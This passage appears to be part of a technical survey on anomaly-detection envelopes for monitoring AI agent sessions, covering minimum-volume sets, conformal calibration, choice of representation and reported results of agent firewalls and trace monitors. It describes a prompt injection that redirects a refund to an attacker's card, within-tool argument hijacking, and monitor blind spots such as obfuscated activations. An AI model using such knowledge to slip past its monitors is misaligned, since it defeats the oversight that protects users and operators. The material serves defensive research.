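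The method also extends to unions of k balls, which suit an agent with several distinct kinds of task. A greedy algorithm finds a region with many sessions per unit of volume, sets those sessions aside and repeats. It needs on the order of kd²/s² sessions and can return on the order of k/s ellipsoids, or about 400 when k = 2 and s = 0.005. An envelope with so many pieces is hard to inspect, which is why *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* (2026) counts the convex pieces of a set as a third measure of quality, alongside coverage and volume.

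### Competing with the best ellipsoid

A ball fits the shop's data poorly because one dollar, one second and one tool call all count as the same distance. An ellipsoid can have a different width for each feature. It can also tilt, so unlike a box, it can exclude a large refund issued within seconds.

Rousseeuw proposed the minimum-volume ellipsoid as a robust estimator in 1985. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery*, know of no earlier polynomial-time algorithm for it with a guarantee on volume. Theirs depends on κ, the ratio of the longest to the shortest axis. Let E be the smallest ellipsoid with axis ratio at most κ and coverage of at least 1 − α. For a parameter θ between 0 and 1, the algorithm returns an ellipsoid G with

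μ(G)^(1/d) ≤ (4κ)^(2θ(1 + 1/d)) · μ(E)^(1/d)

In return, the miss rate may rise from α to the order of α/θ, plus a sampling error of order √(d²/n). With κ = 10, 100 features and θ = 0.1, the factor is 2.1 per dimension and the miss rate may be about ten times α. With θ = 0.01, the factor falls to 1.08, but the miss rate may be a hundred times α. These miss rates ignore an unknown constant. An operator who wants a final miss rate of 1% at θ = 0.1 would have to start from α = 0.001, and the factor would then be relative to an ellipsoid that covers 99.9%.

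The algorithm starts from the smallest ellipsoid around all the sessions within a suitable ball. Standard optimization software can compute this ellipsoid, and the same computation gives each session a weight. The sessions with positive weight all lie on the ellipsoid's surface and keep it large. The algorithm removes each session with a probability equal to its weight, recomputes the ellipsoid and repeats.

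Outliers are the sessions outside E. The weights add up to about d, so each round removes about d sessions. While outliers have at least a share θ of the weight, they make up at least that share of the removals on average. Removing all αn outliers therefore means removing at most about αn/θ sessions in total. For the shop, with α = 0.01 and θ = 0.1, the algorithm might discard 2,000 sessions to remove 200 outliers. Once the outliers have less than a share θ of the weight, they can no longer enlarge the ellipsoid by more than the factor in the theorem. The algorithm doesn't need κ as an input, and the guarantee holds for every κ at once.

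### Nearly flat ellipsoids and correlated features

Strong correlations between features make the best ellipsoid flat. For two features on the same scale with correlation ρ, the natural ellipse has an axis ratio of √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). The table shows how this ratio affects the volume guarantee with ten features and θ = 0.1, assuming no other pair makes the ellipsoid flatter.

| Correlation | Axis ratio κ | Factor in volume |
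|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 540 |
| 0.99 | 14 | 7,100 |
| 0.999 | 45 | 90,000 |

In the extreme case, most sessions lie exactly on a flat surface and the best ellipsoid has zero volume. Suppose the shop records input tokens, output tokens and total tokens, and the total equals the sum of the other two in 99% of sessions but not in those where a call was retried. The best 99% ellipsoid is then flat. An algorithm that guarantees an envelope within some factor of the best volume must also return zero volume, since every multiple of zero is zero, so it would have to find the hidden relation exactly. In general, deciding whether any flat surface contains a given share of the points is NP-hard for some shares.

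Gao and colleagues also show that the guarantee must get worse as κ grows, unless the algorithm is allowed to give up enough coverage. Their proof assumes the Small-Set Expansion conjecture, which is about networks where every node has the same number of links. According to the conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish networks that have a small group of nodes linked mostly to each other from networks where every group of about that size has almost all its links to the outside. If this is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can always achieve a factor below some fixed power of κ per dimension while giving up only a little coverage. The result applies to miss rates as low as 1%, but the formal proof uses axis ratios above d^50, so it doesn't show that the ratios in the table are hard to handle.

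An operator can avoid some of the problem by putting the features on a common scale and removing known duplicates before fitting. However, removing a duplicate loses information if it sometimes differs from the original. For example, the operator may want to see a session whose token total doesn't match the sum of its parts, but an envelope fitted without the total can't detect the mismatch. A separate written rule for the known relation would keep that check.

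### Restoring exact coverage

Both algorithms can miss the coverage target on a finite sample, and the ellipsoid algorithm gives up coverage by design. Calibration on held-out sessions corrects for this. Each held-out session's score is the factor that scales the fitted ellipsoid about its center so that its surface passes through that session. The score at the usual rank sets the ellipsoid's final size.

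Calibration may change the volume a lot. Enlarging an ellipsoid by 5% in every direction multiplies its volume by about 130 in 100 dimensions. For independent sessions, the calibrated envelope keeps its volume guarantee relative to balls with coverage 1 − α + s. The guarantee for ellipsoids is less useful because Gao and colleagues compare the result with an ellipsoid whose miss rate is a constant times αθ, and their proof assumes θ < α. If the constant is 1, a 99% envelope is compared only with ellipsoids that cover more than 99.99%.

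### Training for small volume directly

Other researchers give up the guarantee of a nearly smallest region and use methods that are easier to run. Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, search for a center and a matrix that give the smallest region containing the required share of the data, then rescale that region on a calibration set. Because the search is NP-hard, they offer two alternatives to solving it exactly. One improves the region step by step but may stop at a local optimum. The other replaces the problem with a convex one that standard software can solve completely, but the resulting region may be larger than necessary.

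The two methods gave nearly identical regions on bell-shaped data. On exponential data, extreme values stretched the convex solution outward, while the stepwise method stayed closer to the dense part of the data. The refund amounts in the shop example are exponential, so the stepwise method seems the better choice there.

Braun and colleagues can also learn the type of shape by fitting a number p. Setting p = 2 gives an ellipsoid, a very large p gives a box, and p below 1 gives a shape with inward-curving sides. The learned value was 1.98 for bell-shaped data in two dimensions. For exponential data it was 0.94 in a two-dimensional example and 8.19 in a three-dimensional one, so the value itself gives an operator little information. Another version divides the space into regions with separate values of p, which allows asymmetric shapes. With d features, a full division has 2^d regions, or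 about a million for 20 features.

*On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* gives a finite-sample bound on the excess size, but only for intervals around a prediction. The shop could use such intervals to predict a session's duration from its order value and flag sessions far from the prediction. The width of a 99% interval depends on the 99th percentile of the absolute error, so EffOrt, the paper's method, trains the predictor to minimize that percentile rather than the average squared error that ordinary least squares minimizes. In simulations with 1,000 fitting points, 1,000 calibration points and 90% coverage, EffOrt matched least squares when the errors were bell-shaped and gave shorter intervals when they were asymmetric or heavy-tailed.

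The bound has a calibration term that depends on m and a fitting term that depends on n and the predictor's complexity. Since the complexity is usually large, the operator should use more sessions for fitting than for calibration. The split in the shop example, with 999 of 20,000 sessions used for calibration, is consistent with this advice.

### When normal behavior has another shape

All the volume guarantees for balls and ellipsoids are relative to the best member of the family, which may itself be a bad envelope. Suppose an agent does two kinds of task equally often, and its normal sessions, described by ten features, fill two balls of radius 1 whose centers are 10 apart. The smallest single ball containing both has 30 million times their combined volume, and the smallest ellipsoid has about 13 times. The ellipsoid's center lies halfway between the two groups, where no normal session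 occurs, yet a session exactly there gets the lowest possible anomaly score. More data would not correct this. A union of two balls would fit, but Gao and colleagues leave extending their method to unions of ellipsoids as an open question.

The loss is smaller when normal behavior forms one convex region. John proved in 1948 that every convex region in d dimensions contains an ellipsoid that covers the region when enlarged d times, or √d times if the region is symmetric about a center. Gao and colleagues use this theorem to compete with all convex regions, even though that family has infinite VC dimension. The guarantee then includes an extra factor of at least d per dimension, or √d with symmetry. Actual losses can be far below this limit. For example, a ball that covers 99% of sessions spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube has about 14 times the cube's volume.

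An operator can check for a badly chosen shape by fitting a more flexible envelope, such as a thresholded density estimate, and comparing the two volumes at the same coverage on held-out sessions. If the flexible envelope is much smaller, the simple shape includes unnecessary volume. If it isn't, the simple shape may fit well, or there may be too little data for the flexible method to find a better one.

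## In which representation should behavior be measured?

An ellipsoid that fits badly in one set of coordinates may fit well in another, for example after the operator replaces each refund amount with its logarithm. Changing the coordinates also changes which sessions count as normal, as it did for the 220-dollar refund.

Suppose an agent's session durations, in hours, follow a standard lognormal distribution, so their natural logarithms are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the sessions then take less than an hour. The table compares the smallest 95% set in hours with the smallest on the logarithmic scale.

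| Scale on which the set is smallest | From (hours) | To (hours) | Length in hours | Length in log units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 0.03 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Logarithm of hours | 0.14 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 3.9 |

A session of 0.1 hours, or six minutes, is normal under the first envelope and anomalous under the second. A six-hour session is anomalous under the first and normal under the second. Both envelopes have exactly 95% coverage. Each would flag about 1,000 of 20,000 sessions, but they would agree on only about 500 of those flagged.

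### How coordinates change the density

Let T be an invertible map that gives each session x new coordinates T(x). The change-of-variables formula gives the density in the new coordinates:

f_new(T(x)) = f(x) / |det J(x)|

Here J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of T, and |det J(x)| is the factor by which T stretches volume around x. The density falls where T spreads sessions out. For the logarithm the factor is 1/x, so the new density is x·f(x). When duration is measured in hours, the density at six minutes is 21 times the density at six hours, but on the logarithmic scale the density is 2.8 times as high at six hours as at six minutes.

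*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) uses this formula to show that a change of coordinates can produce almost any density. Its first construction makes the density uniform. With one feature, the map replaces each value with the share of sessions that have a lower value, and these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With several features, it does this for the first feature, then for the second among sessions with the same first value, and so on. In the new coordinates, a region's volume equals its coverage, so every region with 95% coverage is a minimum-volume set.

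Their second construction gives each session any density someone might want. Let w(x) be the desired density, which can be any continuous function that stays above some positive number. The map leaves all features unchanged except the last, x_d, which it replaces by

∫₀^{x_d} f(x₁, …, x_{d−1}, t) / w(x₁, …, x_{d−1}, t) dt

The derivative of this integral with respect to x_d is f/w. The map therefore stretches volume by f/w, and the new density is f/(f/w) = w. For the session durations, someone could choose w = 0.1 between 56 and 64 minutes, where 5% of sessions lie, and w = 1 elsewhere, with the jumps smoothed slightly. The smallest 95% set would then exclude the sessions of about an hour and include one of three days.

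Fixing the distribution in advance doesn't prevent this. Some methods learn coordinates in which the data follow a standard bell curve in every direction, but how close a point is to the center still depends on which coordinates were learned. Le Lan and Dinh prove that with two or more features, for any two points, some continuous invertible map swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. They first map the distribution to a uniform one, then rotate the area around the midpoint between the two points. The rotation is a half turn at the points' distance from the midpoint, so they trade places, and it fades to zero farther out. It preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and undoing the first map restores the original distribution.

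An operator with a perfect density model, and so no estimation error, would still get different envelopes in different coordinates, because tightness is always relative to a representation. More data would only bring the estimate closer to the smallest set in the chosen coordinates. The calibration guarantee holds in any representation, and an invertible change of coordinates preserves coverage because each region maps to one that contains the same sessions.

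### Is a representation legitimate prior knowledge?

Le Lan and Dinh propose the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a continuous invertible change of coordinates should not change the verdict on a session. They argue by analogy with classification, where an ideal classifier gives a photograph the same label whether the file is a bitmap or a JPEG, because the label describes the object in the picture. Likewise, a six-minute session is the same event whether its length is measured in hours or log hours. Methods that threshold a density violate this principle.

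The choice of coordinates can express knowledge. An operator who uses the logarithm of duration judges that the difference between 6 and 12 minutes matters as much as the difference between 6 and 12 hours, which may be sensible. For minimum-volume sets, this judgment amounts to choosing the reference measure μ, which the definition already requires. If the operator fixes μ once and transforms it along with the data, the envelope keeps the same sessions, because the change of coordinates divides the density of the sessions and the density of μ by the same factor. The envelope depends on the coordinates only if someone resets μ to ordinary volume after each change.

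Le Lan and Dinh end up close to this position. They recommend density ratios, which are invariant and compare the density of normal data with an explicit guess at how anomalies are distributed. The remaining dispute is whether anyone has justified the choice of μ. The reply seems convincing for refund amounts, where an operator can justify the choice because the shop's losses are in dollars. It seems weak for a text encoder with 3,072 coordinates. Explaining why equal volumes in those coordinates should be equally suspicious is much harder, because the encoder's developers trained it for another purpose.

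Le Lan and Dinh give an example of how intuitions about similarity affect what looks anomalous. They generate an image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white, one in ten thousand is a particular dark gray, and the rest are darker still. A density threshold can flag the dark gray pixels but not the white ones, although the white ones stand out to a viewer. The density isn't plainly wrong, since the gray pixels are rarer, but it doesn't reflect that viewers see them as nearly black.

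Symbols have a similar problem. Merging or splitting them changes their probabilities, although renaming them doesn't. If the shop records every refund as one symbol, that symbol may have a probability of 30%. If it uses a separate refund symbol for each of 30 payment providers, each might have a probability of only 1%, and an envelope could exclude some of them as rare.

### Why the most probable session can be atypical

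With many features, the point of highest density may not resemble any real session. Suppose a session has 100 independent features, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the center, where every feature is average. But a session's squared distance from the center is a sum of 100 squares that average 1 each, so most sessions lie at a distance of about 10, give or take 0.7. The density at the center is 5 × 10^21 times as high as at distance 10, but the region around the center has so little volume that only about one session in 10^15 comes within a distance of 5.

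The typical set describes where the sessions actually lie. Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, define it for a batch of n sessions as all batches with

| −(1/n)·Σ ln f(xᵢ) − h | < tolerance

where the entropy h is the average value of −ln f(X). With n = 1 this becomes a test for a single session, and it raises an alarm when the density is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low.

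In the example, the 95% minimum-volume set is a ball of radius 11.2. It includes the center, so a session that is average in every respect gets the best possible score. A two-sided test with the same coverage accepts sessions in a shell between distances 8.6 and 11.4 from the center. The shell has about eight times the ball's volume, because removing the center saves almost no volume and the outer edge has to move outward to keep the coverage at 95%. An operator might accept the larger volume to catch sessions that are suspiciously predictable. If f is the probability a language model gives to the session's text, an agent that repeats one stock sentence could produce such a session.

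*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) proposed such a test because deep generative models can give foreign data a higher likelihood than their own training data. The test worked in several of the difficult cases, but Laine and Tomlin point out that it did poorly in others. They identify errors in the learned density as one cause. They generated data from 20 well-separated clusters in 100 dimensions and fitted a model of the correct form five times. Each time, the model used only about 12 of its 20 components and put density in the gaps between clusters. Nearly all real points fell inside the learned typical sets, but only about 40% of the points generated by the learned models fell inside the true typical set. Checking coverage on held-out normal data would not have exposed this error.

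Typicality also depends on coordinates. In Le Lan and Dinh's uniform coordinates, every point is typical. If an operator instead describes the 100 features by a distance from the center and a set of angles, the density peaks at a distance of about 10 and drops to zero at the center, so the densest sessions are the typical ones.

### Candidate representations for agents

The table compares five ways to turn a session into something an operator can draw an envelope in.

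| Representation | Natural reference measure | Dimension | What it discards | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and amounts | Counting for counts, length for amounts | 3 for the shop | Order, text, most arguments | Customers and the agent, through what they do |
| Tool-call sequences | Counting | Grows with the number of calls | Arguments, results, text | The agent and anyone whose text it reads |
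| Text embeddings | Area on a sphere, if only direction matters | 768 or 3,072 per step | Exact values, and order if averaged | Anyone who writes text in the session |
| Learned trajectory embeddings | Volume in the learned space | 128 in one system | Whatever the training goal doesn't need | Also whoever supplies the training data |
| Internal activations | Volume after rescaling | 3,584 to 8,192 per step | Events outside the model | The model's developer, and text writers indirectly |

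Counts and amounts have clear units, so an operator can explain and defend the reference measure. The harness can record them directly, and a customer can change them only by changing what happens in the session. But the same count can mean opposite things in different kinds of work. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared representations on simulated airline and retail customer service tasks using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed session gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen successful one (0.5 is chance). Transcript length scored 0.740 on the airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, and 0.456 on the retail tasks, where failing sessions were slightly shorter.

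Counting is the natural way to measure tool-call sequences, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. Ten tools allow 10,000 sequences of four calls and 100 million of eight. Most long sequences in the shop's record might occur only once, so an envelope made of recorded sequences would flag many normal new ones. The shop could instead record which of the 100 possible pairs of successive calls occur. Naagarajan and Streif tried a similar score, based on transitions absent from successful sessions, and it reached 0.619. Repeated calls and transitions appeared in only 27% of the failed sessions, since an agent that stops early doesn't go on to repeat itself. *TraceAegis* (2025) identifies the user's prompt and the tools' responses as the two main sources of anomalies, so outsiders can influence the sequence through either.

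A text embedding is a list of numbers from a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) embeds each step of a session as 768 numbers, so a session of T steps becomes a T × 768 table. To get a vector of fixed length, it takes the mean and standard deviation over the steps and also keeps the first, middle and last steps. The mean and standard deviation don't depend on the order of the steps, so they stay the same if the refund agent pays before verifying the customer's identity rather than after, as long as the text of each step is unchanged.

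Learned trajectory embeddings are trained on whole sessions. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) represent each action and each response from the environment as 3,072 numbers, then use a small neural network to compress the sequence to 128. They train the network to place successful and failed runs of the same task apart. On new tasks from the same benchmarks, with about 33 labeled runs of each task for comparison, the method had the highest AUROC in seven of nine combinations of benchmark and model. For one model on a customer-service benchmark, it scored 0.950, against 0.928 for the best method that used averaged embeddings.

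This is a success predictor that learns from labeled failures, not an envelope, though an operator could draw an envelope in the 128-dimensional space. That envelope would miss anything that didn't help predict success in training. If no labeled failure involved a refund to the wrong person, training did little to make the network keep information about the recipient. On benchmarks outside its training data, the network did no better than an untrained one. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) adds a second training goal, reconstructing the sequence of actions from the embedding, which limits how much the embedding can discard.

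Gill and colleagues also tested which information their embedding needs. Actions alone or responses alone predicted success nearly as well as both together. Adding the agent's written reasoning didn't help, although they could check this for only one model and one benchmark. Adding each step's position to the network's input lowered the AUROC from 0.906 to 0.814, and shuffling the steps then made almost no difference. In another of the nine combinations, however, a method that used pairs of successive states clearly beat the network, by 0.948 to 0.873. Order may also matter more for harm than for success, as in the example of the refund paid before verification.

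### Scores based on internal activations

Naagarajan and Streif read the agent's activations, the model's internal numbers, at the final layer just before each action. If h is the activation vector at one step, and a and b contain the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over successful sessions, the step's score is

z = ‖(h − a)/b‖ / √d

with the division by b done coordinate by coordinate. The session's score is the highest z among its steps. A threshold on z draws an ellipsoid around normal steps, with axes parallel to the coordinates. The full Mahalanobis distance also lets the ellipsoid tilt. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives it as

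√( (h − a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − a) )

where Σ is the covariance matrix. If the operator recomputes a and Σ each time, no invertible linear map changes this distance. The simpler score z is only immune to rescaling single coordinates, and a curved map such as the logarithm changes both. The simpler score needs far less data, though, since it leaves out the correlations between coordinates.

Rescaling strongly affects which anomalies stand out. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar score to the change in activations from each layer to the next, and finds the most informative anomalies in coordinates that hardly vary on clean inputs. Ordinary distance would hide these anomalies because the coordinates that vary most would dominate it.

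In Naagarajan and Streif's main comparison, activations had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for step count, 0.640 for transcript length and 0.551 for text embeddings. The test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model that succeeded in only 64 of 660 sessions. In most of the failures the agent gave up, so the test provides little evidence about fraud or attacks. In a separate set of failures without any tool error, activations had an AUROC of only 0.624.

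Activation-based scores require access to the model's internals, which rules out many commercial models. A customer can influence activations only through text, but whoever trains the model has more control. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) notes that methods based on internal representations are vulnerable to obfuscation. Activations from different models also lie in different spaces, so *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) keeps a separate profile of normal behavior for each model.

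### Two refund sessions at the same point

In one session, the shop's refund agent handles a returned phone case. It reads the customer's request, looks up the order, refunds 38 dollars to the card on the order and sends a confirmation. In another session, the request contains an attacker's instruction with a different card number, and the agent sends the 38 dollars to that card. Both sessions have four tool calls and take 52 seconds, so both become the point (4, 38, 52). Any envelope in this representation therefore passes both or flags both, however many sessions the shop has recorded.

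The sequence of tool names is also the same. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, call this within-tool hijacking, where the attacker keeps the intended tool and changes a sensitive argument, such as the recipient. Recording the card number would not help much, since most honest customers also have a number the shop hasn't seen before. The sessions differ in where the number came from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records whether each argument's value came from the user's prompt, a trusted source or an untrusted one. The shop could separate these two sessions with a single yes-or-no feature for whether the card number comes from the order record.

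Other pairs look identical even in the complete record. A customer who never sends the goods back can have the same conversation as an honest one. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) therefore counts the states of the environment, along with tool calls, as part of an agent's security-relevant behavior. To tell the two customers apart, the shop would have to add warehouse data to the record.

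Gill and colleagues found a related limit with simulated doctors: the agent could often reach a diagnosis from the model's medical knowledge, whatever happened in the conversation. When they removed the agent's ability to order tests, 62% to 83% of the scenarios, depending on the model, showed no confirmed drop in success. They evaluated their method only on the remaining scenarios, but for every model it still did worse there than on the other two benchmarks.

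### The cost of more features

Dropping a feature can make harmful and harmless sessions permanently indistinguishable, but each added continuous feature sharply increases the data needed for a tight envelope. A yes-or-no feature requires less additional data than a continuous one because it splits the record into two parts, each with its own region, without adding a dimension to either.

Extra features can hide an anomaly even when the operator knows the density perfectly. Suppose the features are independent, each follows a standard normal distribution, and misbehavior shifts one of them by four standard deviations. The table shows how often two envelopes, each with a 1% false alarm rate, would detect the shift. The ball is the minimum-volume set, and the box sets a separate limit for each feature.

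| Number of features | Caught by the ball | Caught by the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 58% | 76% |
| 100 | 11% | 55% |

The ball adds up the squared deviations of all 100 features, so when one feature deviates a lot, chance variation in the other 99 can mask it. The box does better in that case but worse when misbehavior shifts every feature a little. If each feature moves by 0.4 standard deviations, the ball catches 11% of cases and the box about 2.5%. Even with the same features and normal data, which envelope is better depends on the anomalies the operator expects.

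Several small envelopes can be a reasonable compromise. The shop could draw one around amounts and durations and another around activations, and split its false alarm budget evenly between them. Naagarajan and Streif's results suggest that different representations catch partly different failures. With each score set to flag 10% of successful sessions, 62 of 144 failures were flagged by both activations and text embeddings, 18 by activations alone, 28 by text embeddings alone and 36 by neither. The failures that only activations caught were well-formed tool calls with invented details, such as a placeholder order number. Those that only text embeddings caught were short messages handing the customer over to a person.

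### Testing a representation before using it

An operator can look for blind spots before fitting any envelope. The shop could copy some normal sessions, change only the recipient of the refund and recompute the representation. If this moves a session less than repeated runs of the same task normally differ, an envelope is unlikely to catch the change. The operator can also check the scale of the coordinates by fitting the envelope on two plausible scales and reading the sessions that fall inside one envelope but outside the other. In the lognormal example these are 5% of all sessions, and a reviewer might quickly see whether the six-minute or the six-hour sessions deserve attention.

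A complicated representation should also provide information that a simple one doesn't. When Naagarajan and Streif used regression to remove the effect of transcript length from their scores, the AUROC of activations fell from 0.787 to 0.679, so part of the activations' advantage came from length. Text embeddings had an AUROC of 0.543 after this correction, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

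Another useful test is to change something irrelevant to failure. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the model that played the customer, the AUROC of text embeddings fell from 0.805 to 0.547, even though they had embedded only the agent's side of the conversation. The AUROC of activations went from 0.781 to 0.810. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, which show whether a monitor flags unfamiliar conversations as unsafe. Unfamiliarity can still be a useful signal. In the same paper, adding activation distance and perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model) to a trained safety classifier raised the share of unforeseen failures it caught from 39% to 45%.

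If the operator has some labeled failures, a classifier can help show why an envelope misses them. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) found that simple linear classifiers could separate successful from failing steps using the activations of a Llama-2 agent. The activations therefore contained information about failure, but fitting an envelope only to normal sessions can't identify the direction that separates failures from successes. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on labeled actions from teams of agents. The best detector trained only on normal actions had an AUROC of 0.70, and the best trained with full labels had 0.88. The two used different inputs, a graph and a table of features, so labels may not explain the whole difference.

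If the envelope fails but a classifier succeeds on the same features, the operator can rescale the features or select among them. If the classifier also fails despite enough labeled examples, the representation probably lacks the necessary information and needs a new feature. The operator should make these changes, like the choice of score, without looking at the calibration sample.

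## How well do envelopes learned from agent traces perform?

The better systems that learn normal behavior from agent traces catch roughly 90% or more of attacks in their developers' tests. Their false alarm rates, where they can be calculated, are between about 2% and 10%. Attacks are rare in ordinary use, so at these rates nearly every alarm would be false.

### System-call monitoring in the 1990s

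*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) traces the idea to computer security research by Forrest and colleagues, who showed in 1996 that short sequences of system calls characterize the normal behavior of a Unix program. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, such as to open a file. Unfamiliar sequences suggest that someone is exploiting the program. In 1999, Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter studied alternative ways to model the same kind of data.

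The simplest monitor of this type slides a window along each recorded run and stores every short sequence. With a window of three calls, the run "open, read, write, close" gives two entries: "open, read, write" and "read, write, close". If a later run contains "open, read, close", the monitor raises an alarm because that sequence isn't in the store. The envelope consists of all runs made up entirely of stored sequences, so it can include runs that were never recorded.

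Tool calls resemble system calls, but their arguments matter more. Dang points out that older system-call monitors check only the order of calls, while an agent's calls carry text and numbers that vary a lot between normal sessions.

### Envelopes learned from normal sessions alone

Dang's own system is a firewall that keeps the older method for the order of calls and adds limits on their arguments. The normal sessions come from ToolBench, a public collection of tool-use traces, and represent a customer-service agent with 15 tools. Dang built the model from 400 sessions and held back 100. Each state in the model is a tool name plus the names of up to three preceding calls. The firewall blocks a call if it never follows the current state in the recorded sessions, or if an argument is outside its limits. Numbers must fall between the smallest and largest recorded values, with a 5% margin at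 either end, and most text must be close in meaning to recorded text.

Nobody chooses a miss rate for these limits, so coverage depends on how often a path occurs in the record. Suppose the refund shop set its limits on refund amounts this way. About 0.4% of normal refunds would fall outside the limits on a path with 400 recorded refunds, but about 48% would on a path with three, because a new amount is often below the lowest of three or above the highest. By default the firewall discards states with fewer than three recorded continuations, so paths with very few records can remain.

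Dang ran 1,000 attacks of each of five kinds in each of five scenarios from Agent Security Bench, a public test suite. In the three scenarios with structured workflows (customer service, operating-system automation and database administration), 2.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 79.0% without a firewall and 12.8% with Aegis, a firewall that doesn't track the order of calls within a session. Across all five scenarios, 5.6% succeeded. Some of this protection doesn't need a model of sequences. In customer service, 42% of the multi-step attempts to steal data failed because they ended in a tool that never occurs in the normal sessions, so a list of permitted tools would have stopped them too. In operating-system automation, where the agent has 45 tools, that share was only 15%.

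On the 100 held-out normal sessions, the firewall caused two tasks to fail, a benign task failure rate of 2.0% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 7.0%). The share of sessions with an alarm may be higher, since an agent can sometimes recover from a blocked call. The firewall blocked 12 calls in total, so between 2 and 12 sessions had at least one alarm. When Dang increased the corpus to 5,000 sessions, the failure rate fell to 0.2%. A nonzero rate that low requires at least 500 test sessions, but Dang doesn't state how many there were.

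The same experiments included a set of attacks that start with normal-looking steps. All of them succeeded when a state included one preceding call, 45% succeeded with two, and none did with three. With four and five preceding calls, however, the benign task failure rate rose to 3.2% and 7.1%, because the same sessions were spread across more states and many legitimate steps became too rare to keep.

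Dang tested 1,000 artificial sequences for stealing data and found that 14 followed permitted paths, none of which achieved its aim. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only 14 sequences, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of sequences that follow permitted paths runs from 0 to 23.2%. Dang identifies the checks on text arguments as the firewall's main weakness and leaves strengthening them to future work.

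*TraceAegis* also learns its rules from normal sessions but relies on a language model for part of the judgment. The sessions come from two simulated agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that handles purchase requests. The method divides each sequence of tool calls into small units, and a language model summarizes the conditions under which each unit normally occurs, such as which symptoms lead to an orthopedics referral. The method has no numerical threshold to adjust and raises an alarm if a new session contains an unknown unit or breaks a condition.

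With the two best language models, the method in *TraceAegis* caught 96% to 97% of abnormal sessions for the hospital agent and 93% for the purchasing agent. The paper reports precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of anomalies caught), but not a false alarm rate. Its figures are consistent with a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions in which 10 to 23 normal sessions (about 3% to 8%) raised an alarm.

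The learned rules can raise both detection and false alarms. On purchase requests, the model GPT-OSS-120B alone caught 49% of anomalies, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. Adding the rules raised these rates to 93% and 6%. The researchers also tried the method at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The method flagged 132 of 140 deliberately altered sequences. The reported accuracy of 94.3% counts only those altered sequences, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

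### Systems that also use examples of anomalies

*Trajectory Guard* trains on 5,752 normal action sequences from two public datasets, Galileo and AgentAlign, but it needs anomalies to set its threshold. GPT-5 produced these by inserting one to three wrong steps into normal sequences. The chosen threshold maximizes the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on a balanced mix of normal and altered sequences. An operator who expects one bad session in thousands would want a much stricter threshold.

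In the final test, the method caught 91% of 836 artificial anomalies. Its precision and recall imply a false alarm rate of about 4% on AgentAlign and between 9% and 10% on Galileo. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 on sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of eleven or more.

*Trajectory Guard* compares its own method with standard ones that are closer to a textbook envelope. These represent each sequence by the average of its steps' text embeddings. A one-class support vector machine flagged 71% of the anomalies, but its precision of 0.45 implies that it also flagged roughly 73% of the normal sequences, so it did no better than guessing. An isolation forest, which scores points by how easily random cuts separate them from the rest, did slightly worse. According to the paper, these methods did poorly because averaging dilutes the few wrong steps. If so, the main problem is the representation,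 and more normal sessions would not have helped much.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier rather than an envelope. They took correct sessions from a public collection called AgentBank, altered one step in each and had a language model continue from there. They then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 labeled sessions, half normal and half anomalous. The classifier takes the full text of a session as input, labels it normal or anomalous, and identifies the first faulty step.

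The trained model had a precision of 83% and a recall of 82%. If these figures refer to the anomalous sessions, about 17% of normal sessions raised an alarm. The model identified the faulty step in 54% of cases, while models without this training did so in less than 10%. The training anomalies include needless repetition and detours, so an alarm doesn't always mean that anyone is at risk.

The table compares the four systems. They faced different tests, so the percentages don't rank them.

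| System | Normal sessions | Representation | Boundary | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang's firewall | ToolBench | Tool names in order, with arguments | Recorded steps and argument limits | 2.0% of normal tasks fail | 2.2% of attacks succeed in structured workflows |
| *TraceAegis* | Two simulated agents | Small units of tool calls, with conditions | Recorded units, plus a language model's check | About 3–8% | 93–97% |
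| *Trajectory Guard* | Galileo and AgentAlign | Learned embedding of task and steps | Threshold tuned on artificial anomalies | About 4–10% | 91% |
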